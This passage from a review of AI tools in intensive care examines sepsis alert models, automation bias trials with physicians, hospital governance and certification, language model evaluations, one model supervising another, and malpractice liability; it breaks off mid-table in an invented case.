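- the three past cases that had influenced it most

Festor and colleagues found that doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors did not go back to the monitor or the chart to work out what was wrong. They seem to have judged the dose against what they already knew about the patient.

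This is weak evidence that explanations don't help. With 19 doctors, the study could have missed a real difference, and 94 is a quarter more than 75. The researchers also used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so even a doctor who studied them closely couldn't have used them to spot the unsafe dose. The experiment therefore couldn't show what a good explanation would achieve.

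The study is stronger evidence against relying on doctors' opinions of explanations. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. A hospital that chooses a product by asking staff whether they like its explanations may learn little about whether staff will use those explanations.

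### A timing fault that ordinary tests miss

Doctors can reject an extreme dose because it looks wrong, but some faults in treatment models would produce doses that look normal. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) examines a fault that arises when developers prepare the training data. Doctors change treatment at irregular times, perhaps twice in one hour and then not for five. Developers often divide the record into equal blocks of time and treat each block as one decision to simplify the calculations.

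A model trained on such data learns what to do when decisions always come at fixed intervals. In a simulated trial, models of this kind adapted poorly when the timing became unpredictable. Tests on past records did not reveal the problem if those records had been divided in the same way as the training data, because the timing then matched what the model had learned. That trial did not involve a sepsis model, so it can't show how much harm the fault would do in sepsis. But the doctors in Festor's simulation had heard that their system had done well on past records, and that could also be true of a system with this fault.

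### Weak advice in difficult cases

Doctors may also improve on bad advice instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 sepsis patients had received. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex treatment decisions, with the system's imperfect advice shown in one of three formats.

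Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the advice, they would have done so in only 31.8%. The researchers think the advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment and then adapt it.

The result is encouraging for human oversight, because physicians most need to correct such a system in complex cases. However, the 31.8% is what a physician would achieve by following every recommendation, not what physicians would achieve without advice. The comparison therefore shows that physicians resisted the system's errors, but not that they did better with the system than without it.

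### Language models and trained physicians

A large language model can write a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis, which may make its errors harder to spot than an incorrect dose. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

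The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

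| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The score is an average over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with errors, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those.

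NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who never opened a flawed recommendation couldn't be misled by it, so the effect on those who did may have been larger than the average effect.

Every participant had been trained, so the trial can't show whether training helped. It shows only that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial also took place outside intensive care, and its cases did not let physicians observe a patient over several hours.

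### Is the machine to blame?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that people respond similarly to any wrong information. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also misdiagnose the patient, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't resolve this objection, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. It had no group without advice, and no group that received the same wrong advice from a human. Invented scores show why both missing groups are needed. Suppose physicians who work alone score 80.

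| | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a colleague's |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 90 | 89 |
| Wrong advice | 70 | 71 |

A trial that compared only right and wrong AI advice would show a loss of 20 points. But physicians with wrong AI advice do only 10 points worse than they would alone. The other 10 points are the improvement that right advice would have given them. Physicians do 9 points worse than alone when the wrong advice comes from a colleague, so only one point of the loss is specific to AI. If they had done only 2 points worse with a colleague's wrong advice, 8 of the 10 points would be automation bias and the objection would fail.

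*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial that did include a group without AI. Its 22 physicians, eleven in each group, read 16 cases, and the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses omitted the correct one in half of them. The groups were too small to measure a moderate effect precisely, and neither received human advice.

The experiment in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) used the other control. Physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as the output of an AI system. They could therefore attribute a difference in how physicians treated the advice to the label.

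Nagendran and colleagues describe another chest X-ray experiment by Gaube's team, in which experts felt more confident when advice was labelled as coming from AI but were no more or less accurate. This supports the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for experts reading X-rays.

The experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors does not establish that AI advice influences doctors more than other doctors' prescriptions do. Only the AI advice shifted their doses by a statistically significant amount, but the shifts in fluid were fairly similar, at 90 ml an hour with AI advice and 70 ml with other doctors' prescriptions, and there may be no real difference between a significant result and a non-significant one. The two kinds of advice also recommended different doses. A better test would show intensive-care doctors the same unsafe dose, attributed to an AI system for some and to a consultant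 for others, and include a group with no advice.

Doctors may follow wrong AI advice because they trust machines too much or because they accept any plausible advice too readily. A wrong diagnosis harms patients either way, but the explanation matters for prevention. If doctors trust machines too much, hospitals should warn them about machines in particular, but such warnings address only part of the problem if doctors accept any plausible advice too readily. Even if doctors accept a colleague's wrong advice just as readily, a mistaken colleague misleads the staff on one unit, while a faulty model can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

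### Correct alerts that nobody acts on

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow good advice from a machine. In their eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues consider it less dangerous than automation bias, because a doctor who ignores the machine falls back on the usual standard of care. This view is reasonable for a program that suggests doses for a patient already under treatment. It is much less convincing for an alert about a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, since the usual care for that patient may be no treatment.

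Frequent false alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or stop responding. Response rates are consistent with this effect. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts, whereas clinicians responded to most COMPOSER and TREWS alerts, which were relatively infrequent. But the hospitals also differed in software, staffing and how they counted responses, so the number of alerts may explain only part of the difference.

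Even a fairly good model can help few patients if staff rarely act on its alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the model correctly flagged 240 of the 400 who had sepsis. If staff acted on a random 13% of its alerts, they would help about 31 septic patients and ignore correct alerts for the other 209. Effective sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 8%.

In practice, staff don't dismiss alerts at random. They have information about the patient that the model lacks, and may dismiss mostly the false alarms. When seven in eight alerts are wrong, staff are right to dismiss most of them, and a hospital that simply pressed them to accept more would prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics.

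Staff find it hard to learn which alerts deserve attention. Karandeep Singh, who helped test Epic's model at Michigan, told Malcom that sepsis is often unclear while it is developing and certain only afterward. A nurse who dismisses an alert at the start of a shift may have gone home before anyone knows whether the alert was right. The next day, staff fall back on a general impression that the alerts are usually wrong, which is true but doesn't help them identify the ones that are right.

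The acknowledgement figures from single hospitals can't separate alarm fatigue from this sensible scepticism. To measure alarm fatigue, researchers could randomly assign some wards a high alert threshold and others a low one, then compare how staff responded to patients whose scores were high enough to trigger an alert on either kind of ward. If staff on the wards with more alerts ignored alerts for these patients more often, the extra alerts would be the likely cause.

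### What reduces each error

Explanations are the most common proposal for preventing automation bias, but the evidence for them is poor. In Jabbour's experiment, the largest of these tests, they did not stop the biased model from misleading clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when an explanation was added, but the last gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

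Explanations could make automation bias worse. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-clinicians were influenced more by advice that came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or bad. The participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the advice.

The same effect might help reduce the opposite error, ignoring right advice. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) argues that clinicians need to understand a recommendation before they will trust it, and Henry and colleagues thought that TREWS got more responses partly because it showed why it had flagged a patient. Neither shows that explanations help staff accept correct alerts more than incorrect ones. An explanation that raises acceptance of all alerts will help only if most of them are correct.

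Warnings tied to individual recommendations have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians, all trained in AI, into two groups. Both diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

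Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the loss in the first trial. The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the coloured lights together, so the trial can't show which helped.

The lights may also work less well on real errors than on planted ones. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so three other models had a good chance of detecting the errors. If all the models make the same mistake about a rare disease, they could give the wrong diagnosis a green light, and the physician would then have more reason to accept it. This trial did not take place in intensive care either. Before a unit relied on such lights, they would need to be tested on errors that the models had made themselves.

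The format of the advice can also help. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians given simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those given less prescriptive advice. This is surprising, because less prescriptive advice leaves more room for independent thought. The experiment was large and involved the right kind of doctor, but it used only six hypothetical decisions. MIT News reports that framing also mattered in an experiment on biased advice in emergencies, so hospitals should test the wording of their own alerts before assuming one format is safest.

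For chest X-rays, another option is to divide the work between doctor and machine. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied this for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure common in intensive care. The AI model was more accurate on easy X-rays and physicians were more accurate on difficult ones. When the model read each X-ray first and referred uncertain cases to physicians, overall accuracy was higher than for either physicians or the model alone. Physicians don't see the model's confident readings under this strategy, so they can't be swayed by the wrong ones or correct them. The strategy is therefore safe only if the model is rarely both confident and wrong, which a hospital would have to check on its own patients.

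Access to a senior doctor is a simpler safeguard. In Festor's simulation, it raised the share of unsafe doses stopped or referred from 83% to 92%, but the increase was not statistically significant and its benefit depends on the senior making the right decision. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the technology's limits might also have helped the two doctors who gave in to the nurse, but they did not test this.

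The most promising remedy for ignored alerts is to send fewer and better ones to someone who has time to respond, as the COMPOSER and TREWS teams tried to do. The evidence for this comes from comparisons between hospitals and is weaker than the randomised evidence on warnings. Raising the alert threshold would also reduce the number of alerts, but it would miss more septic patients, and a hospital would have to weigh those missed cases against the alerts that staff would stop ignoring.

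## Who supervises the tools, and proposals for broader assistants

Each hospital has to decide whether to use a sepsis model, how sensitive to make it and when to turn it off. Researchers now propose assistants that would handle many tasks for a whole intensive care unit. These assistants would be much harder to supervise than a single risk score.

### Five decisions for a hospital

In the US, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems and technology companies, have published joint guidance on how hospitals should manage AI. CHAI (2025) announced the guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, on 17 September 2025. It is voluntary and covers everything from diagnosis to billing. The table compares it with five decisions that a hospital must make about a sepsis alert.

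| Decision | Advice from the Joint Commission and CHAI | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool | Set up a formal governance group, led by someone with technical expertise, and keep the hospital's board informed | Who has the final say |
| Test it locally | Ask whether the vendor will tune or validate the tool on patients like the hospital's own | Whether to run it silently first, and who judges the results |
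| Set the alert threshold | None | Who sets it |
| Monitor accuracy, including by patient group | Name the people responsible, and check tools that affect patient care more often | How large a fall in accuracy requires action |
| Switch it off | Report continuing errors to hospital leaders and the vendor | Who can stop the tool, and how quickly |

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a 2026 proposal from cardiology, recommends that an oversight body approve each tool's intended use, eligible patients, prohibited uses and monitoring measures before launch, and that each tool have a named clinical owner. For a sepsis model, the body might allow use in adults, prohibit it in children and name a senior intensive-care doctor as the owner. The hospital should also keep its own record of the version in use, even if the vendor supplies the updates.

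A tool can escape this scrutiny if it comes inside other equipment. Tan, Modra and Hensman (2025), in *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist*, imagine an intensive care unit buying an ultrasound machine with built-in diagnostic software. A publication reports that the software is very accurate, but the buyer discovers that its developers trained it only on cardiology patients from general wards. Tan and colleagues, who work in Australian intensive care, found no dedicated ethical framework for unit leaders who buy and oversee AI. They suggest reporting AI tools to existing safety and quality committees. This avoids creating another committee, but it only works if buyers realise that a machine contains AI.

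A silent run can also test whether a model would fit into staff's daily work, according to *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after surgery. Technical staff can run the test, but the clinicians who would receive the alerts are better placed to judge whether the model fits their work and whether the number of alerts is manageable. The vendor should not make that judgement alone, because it has a financial interest in the launch.

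Setting the threshold is also a clinical decision, and the study of Epic's second version showed that one hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Each hospital therefore needs someone who can interpret its own test results and knows how many alerts its staff can handle.

Monitoring has to check each patient group separately, because a good average can hide poor accuracy in one group. Tan and colleagues describe research in which the SOFA score consistently overestimated Black patients' risk of death. Triage tools that used the score then gave too many of these patients a lower priority for intensive care.

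Such differences are hard to detect in a single hospital. Suppose a hospital has 300 sepsis cases a year, 30 of them in a minority group, and its model catches 60% of cases. The margin of error for that group is about 17 percentage points either way, so a fall to 45% could look like chance. Hospitals with comparable versions of the model can pool their results.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a failing tool at night or at weekends. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, weeks after COVID-19 patients began to arrive. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends that hospitals be able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version when safety problems appear. One sensible arrangement would let the senior clinician on duty suspend the alerts and the oversight body decide whether to restart them. Staff would need to know about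 the suspension at once, because they may otherwise take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on its guidance (Digital Health Insights, 2026). CHAI had released more detailed governance playbooks the week before (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). The programme assesses how an organisation manages AI and does not certify individual products (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*), so a certified hospital could still have an inaccurate sepsis alert, although it should be more likely to notice the problem.

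### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they test at least some of them on local data. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using such models in 2024. About nine in ten of those hospitals used them to predict inpatients' risks, a category that includes sepsis warnings. The table shows how many of the hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them.

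| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias between patient groups | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Testing has become more thorough. The share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for bias has risen from 44% in 2023 to 57%. But only 41% of independent hospitals with predictive models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems.

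These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals watch their sepsis alerts. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and those that manage AI well may have been more willing to respond. The question covered all predictive models, so a hospital could test its scheduling and billing software, leave its sepsis model untested and still answer "most". Tests on data from anywhere in the same health system also counted, so a small hospital could have relied on results from a larger one.

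The survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group or official, and a quarter named four. Several groups can bring more expertise, but each may assume another is checking the sepsis model.

Hospitals that intend to monitor a model may still be unable to detect when it is failing. Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that many health systems lack the expertise and infrastructure for routine monitoring. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence from monitoring systems in routine clinical use. Hospitals therefore have little evidence about which arrangements catch problems in time, although they have plenty of advice on what to monitor.

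### What a panel of 22 specialists recommended

Intensive-care specialists have also published recommendations. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi et al., 2025) presents the consensus of 22 experts, including clinicians and developers. Four chairs chose them for their recognised contributions to AI in critical care. The panel reached its conclusions through repeated discussion, without voting or formally grading the evidence, because its members considered the field too new and too many questions unanswered.

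The recommendations cover four areas:

- **Human-centred use:** AI should take over paperwork so that clinicians have more time with patients, and hospitals should set up AI committees.
- **Training:** clinicians should learn how models work and how to judge an uncertain output, for example by asking whether it fits known biology.
- **Data:** hospitals should record data in standard formats and share them, or train models together without moving patient records.
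- **Governance:** regulators should require monitoring after launch and clarify who is liable for harm.

Many of these proposals fit the evidence from sepsis models. Standard formats would make it easier to test a model at another hospital, and monitoring could reveal a loss of calibration. However, the paper does not show that hospitals with AI committees have safer tools, and without votes, readers can't tell how strongly the members agreed. A panel chosen for its work on AI may also be more optimistic about the technology than other intensive-care staff.

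The panel is unclear about how much proof a tool needs before clinical use. It asks for rigorous evaluation of safety and efficacy first, but also favours continuous monitoring over "rigid pre-market restrictions". Both could apply if regulators demanded more evidence for riskier tools, but the panel does not say whether a sepsis alert would need a randomised trial.

Cecconi and colleagues also say that AI systems in critical care inherently change as they take in new data. Freyer and colleagues, however, found that the tools currently on the market are mostly fixed. Real-time auditing may be a good idea for constantly changing models in the future, but a hospital with a locked sepsis model has a more immediate need for regular checks on drift.

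### What clinicians and developers want people to control

In a Swiss study, *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) asked clinicians and data scientists how people and AI should divide the work of an intensive care unit. They interviewed 25 doctors and 36 nurses and surveyed 19 data scientists from several regions of the world. The researchers split the work into six tasks. In three survey rounds, the data scientists chose how much of each task AI should perform, and saw the group's anonymous answers before choosing again.

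| Task | Level the data scientists preferred |
|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | AI works alone, and people step in when something goes wrong |
| Documentation; analysing medical data | AI could work alone, but people make it more reliable |
| Diagnosis; prescribing | AI assists, and people are always needed |
| Talking with patients | AI offers no significant help |

The clinicians largely agreed that they should have the final say on diagnosis and treatment, mainly for patient safety. They welcomed automatic monitoring only if it was reliable enough that they didn't have to keep watching it. One nurse complained that current systems require staff to do the monitoring anyway, which doubles the effort.

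Support for automatic monitoring was weaker than the study's consensus suggests. In the last round, 72.7% of the data scientists chose it, just above the 70% that counted as agreement. The paper reports two experts as 18.2% of the group, which implies that 11 people answered this part of the survey, not 19. If so, eight of them chose automatic monitoring.

One data scientist argued that patients would not die if automatic monitoring sometimes failed. That may be true when a nurse would soon notice the problem anyway, but it is a poor assumption for sepsis, because treatment may start hours late if staff rely on the system and it misses a patient.

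Bienefeld and colleagues argue that if clinicians can't interpret or influence a system, legal responsibility should move to someone else, such as its provider. Otherwise, a hospital should not use an unreliable system that its staff can't interpret. The principle is reasonable, but it comes from opinions about future systems and was not tested in a working unit.

### From one risk score to a unit-wide coordinator

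Freyer and colleagues sort intensive-care AI into five classes by how many tasks a system performs and how many patients it covers, and describe the human role in each. A person "in the loop" decides what to do with each output, while a person "on the loop" watches the system act and can intervene.

| Class | Example | Human role | Authorised product for intensive care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool, one patient | Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure | In the loop | Yes |
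| Narrow tool, many patients | CLEWICU, which predicts instability across a unit | In the loop | Yes |
| Broad assistant, one patient | A research system that combines notes and test results to suggest diagnoses | In or on the loop | No |
| Broad assistant, many patients | A proposed system that summarises every patient's condition and suggests tasks for staff | In or on the loop | No |
| Coordinator of other tools | A proposed system that chooses which tool to run, alerts the team and starts diagnostic tests | On the loop, or no human oversight | No |

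A tool that covers many patients can treat some of them unfairly even if it does only one job. If it ranks patients by risk, moving one person up the list moves others down. A model that underestimates risk in one group can therefore direct staff away from those patients, even if nobody intended to ration care.

Broad assistants are difficult to test because they have so many possible outputs. Researchers can compare a sepsis score with later diagnoses, but an assistant might summarise a chart correctly, suggest the wrong diagnosis and then propose a sensible test. A language model can also invent plausible information or give different answers to the same question. Medical device rules fit narrow tools fairly well but would need to change for broad assistants.

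When a coordinator links several tools, a change that is safe for one tool can make the whole system less safe. For example, if a hospital lowers the threshold on its sepsis model, the model will flag more patients, and the coordinator might then order more scans and delay one for a patient with a stroke. Testing each part separately would not reveal this problem, because the sepsis model and the scanner would both be working as designed.

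Freyer and colleagues propose introducing broad systems in stages, starting with tests on stored data and simulations. Staff would then supervise each system in use, and its autonomy would increase gradually. A coordinator would also need clear limits on its authority, and staff should be able to reverse its actions easily. By that standard, it could reasonably notify a doctor but should not give a drug, because staff cannot undo a dose.

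### How language models perform on critical-care cases

Language models have done well in examinations. *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models* (2025) tested five models on 1,181 multiple-choice questions at the level of the European Diploma in Intensive Care, and compared the models with 350 physicians on a 77-question practice test.

| | 1,181 questions | 77-question practice test |
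|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 89.0% |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 87.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% | 80.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.7% | 66.5% |
| Physicians | not tested | 61.9% |
| Random guessing | 41.5% | 42.7% |

All the models except GPT-3.5-turbo significantly outperformed the physicians. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But an exam question supplies the important facts and lists the right answer among the options, whereas a doctor at the bedside has to decide which facts to collect and may have to act before the results arrive. The questions also came from an online database, so some may have been in the models' training data.

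Other studies have used real patients. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model built for critical care with three general-purpose models, using past cases from one hospital. This design is good for comparing models because each one diagnoses the same patients. It is less useful for predicting their performance at the bedside, because past records already reflect what the doctors suspected. Tests of Epic's first sepsis model had the same problem.

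*Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (2026), by Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, compared advice from ChatGPT and Gemini with physicians' decisions about whether patients could leave intensive care. The team collected cases as they arose between September 2024 and May 2025. The study concerns discharge, not diagnosis, and agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure of safety, because a model that gives the same advice as a physician who discharges a patient too early counts as right.

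The 2026 study *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how well a ChatGPT model and two experienced intensive-care specialists predicted which patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain after a burst aneurysm had caused bleeding around it. At each of three phases of care, the model ranked patients by risk about as well as the specialists, within a margin set in advance.

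The result depended partly on how the specialists and the model expressed risk. The specialists used four categories, while the model gave probabilities, which can separate patients whom a specialist would put in the same category. When the researchers reduced the model's probabilities to four categories, they could no longer show that it matched the specialists in the first phase. The model gave false reassurance less often, but only because it classed more patients as high-risk. Its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

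None of these tests shows what would happen if intensive-care doctors used a language model's diagnoses to treat patients. The closest example of live use is the later version of COMPOSER, but its language model does one narrow task inside a larger system with fixed rules, so it is a poor guide to how a general diagnostic assistant would perform.

Hospitals are already installing more general software. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI in their record systems, and another 24.7% planned to do so within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. These figures cover any use of generative AI, including paperwork, so they do not show how many hospitals use it for diagnosis.

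### Can one clinician check everything?

A doctor can't realistically check every output of a system that runs continuously. Suppose one doctor is responsible for 12 patients and a sepsis model scores each one every 15 minutes. The model would produce 576 scores in a 12-hour shift. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take nearly five hours, and many units use more than one tool.

Hospitals avoid this problem by showing staff only the scores above a threshold. But staff who check only these alerts would not find any of the patients the model missed, such as the 160 in the earlier example of 10,000 patients. Cecconi and colleagues warn that clinicians may delay antibiotics if they trust a model that has missed an unusual infection.

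Each output from a broad assistant would take longer to check. A doctor can read a summary of a patient's condition in a minute, but comparing it with the record might take five. If the assistant produced a new summary every hour for each of 12 patients, checking them properly would take the whole hour. A nurse with one or two patients could check more often, but might not have the training to judge a complicated diagnosis.

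Bienefeld and colleagues say that people can't continuously monitor automated systems and that near-perfect systems should therefore run with less supervision. The arithmetic supports the first point, but current sepsis models are much less accurate than that, so the second point offers little help in supervising them. Hospitals could instead require a person to approve any output that would change treatment, and check a random sample of the rest. In the same example, about 2% of unflagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to review about 50 unflagged records to find each missed case. Sampling is too slow to rescue most individual patients, but it could show that the model is missing more cases than expected.

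### One language model supervising another

Freyer and colleagues suggest that a second AI system could do some of this checking. They take the idea of "agentic oversight", in which one language model supervises another's output, from Kim and colleagues. Freyer and colleagues propose that regulators could require an independent supervisor for a system that coordinates other tools, but they do not report testing this in intensive care.

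A supervising model could probably catch errors that conflict with information in the patient's record. It might detect that an assistant recommended penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it, or cited a blood test that nobody had done. It could compare every summary with the full record, which a busy doctor can't do.

It would be much less useful if both models had the same information or had learned the same mistake. If a nurse entered the wrong weight, both models could approve the wrong dose.

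The number of errors shared by the assistant and the model supervising it makes a large difference. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the supervisor catches 80% of the errors the two models don't share and none of the ones they do.

| | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 60 |

The supervisor would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the 900 correct recommendations, staff would receive 90 false alarms along with the 40 or 80 correct ones. A supervisor meant to save doctors time could bring back alarm fatigue.

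Using a model from a different company might reduce shared errors, but many models learn from similar text. Asking the same model twice is a weaker safeguard, because each of the five models in the examination study repeated some of its wrong answers. The supervisor also shouldn't rely on the assistant's stated confidence, because confidence matched accuracy poorly in the brain-haemorrhage study.

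The closest evidence on using one language model to supervise another comes from a trial by Qazi and colleagues. Ratings from three language models helped physicians deal with planted errors, but the physicians still made the decisions. A fair test of a supervising model would use the assistant's own errors, count false alarms, and compare the supervisor with a simple program that checks doses and allergies. If the simple program caught most of the same errors, a hospital would have little reason to add a second language model.

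Freyer and colleagues say that any failure of the supervisor, such as a missed error or a wrong flag, must be traceable to someone with clear responsibility, and that people must be able to override the system. They hold the hospital responsible for human oversight and monitoring during use, and the maker responsible for its product. In practice, the hospital would have to name the person who receives the supervisor's warnings and decide what happens if that person doesn't respond. It would also need to record which version of each model was running, what information each received and whether anyone overrode the result. Without those records, investigators might not be able to tell whether the mistake came from the assistant, the supervisor or a member of staff.

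## Who answers for an error

A patient harmed after a wrong sepsis score can complain about the doctor to a licensing board, sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, or sue the software's maker over a defective product. Each route has its own test, so the same error can leave the doctor blameless and the maker liable, or the reverse.

### What a patient has to prove

| Route | Usually against | What the patient must show | Possible result |
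|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | The doctor | Grounds for a complaint; the board then investigates | Reprimand, fine, retraining or loss of licence |
| Negligence | The doctor and the hospital | A duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused | Compensation |
| Product liability | The maker | A defect, an injury, and a causal link between them | Compensation |

The test for negligence is broadly the same in the United States and Germany, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). The main difference is who applies it. In the US, a lay jury usually chooses between experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

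Most arguments about negligence are about whether the doctor breached the duty of care. US courts traditionally compared the doctor's conduct with what other doctors customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, adopted a standard of reasonable care instead. Custom can inform that standard but doesn't determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*.

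The change could matter for sepsis alerts. At the health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts, a doctor who ignored one could say that colleagues did the same. That is a strong defence if custom sets the standard, but under the new test a jury could decide that the custom was careless. But the institute can't change state law, and in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many courts to keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

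### What US medical boards expect of doctors

State medical boards license doctors and have no power over software makers. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards, says in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and should answer for any harm.

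The federation expects doctors to know how a tool works and what data its developers trained it on. Doctors should be able to give a reason for following the tool's advice, and should write down their reason for departing from it. Following advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well, so a board could find fault even when there is no injury for a court to compensate. If the tool is a "black box" whose workings nobody can trace, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

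Each board decides how to use this guidance. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) cites it and warns that failing to understand or oversee AI properly could count as unprofessional conduct. The federation has since set up a group to draft further recommendations, particularly on AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor (FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026)).

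Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected in 2024 that the federation's policy created a new duty and made doctors solely liable, Law360 reported. He made a similar complaint about a rule the US health department issued that year under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The rule required health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination caused by their decision-support tools. Those providers include hospitals, so Ehrenfeld went too far in saying that the clinician alone would be liable.

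### A retrained model misses a patient

An invented case shows how the responsibilities overlap. A year ago, a hospital raised the alert threshold on its sepsis model from 20 to 30 to reduce false alarms. Last month, the maker released a retrained version. A patient in intensive care after bowel surgery develops a fever, fast breathing and confusion. The new version gives a score of 24, so no alert appears. The doctor checks the score, puts the symptoms down to the operation and waits. Six hours later the patient's blood pressure collapses and the doctor orders antibiotics, but the patient dies. Investigators then run the old version on the same data and get 34.

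The old version would have triggered an alert, and so would the old threshold. A doctor who went by the symptoms might have given antibiotics without an alert. All three parties contributed to the delay, but that doesn't make them all liable.

| Party | What it owed the patient | Records that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
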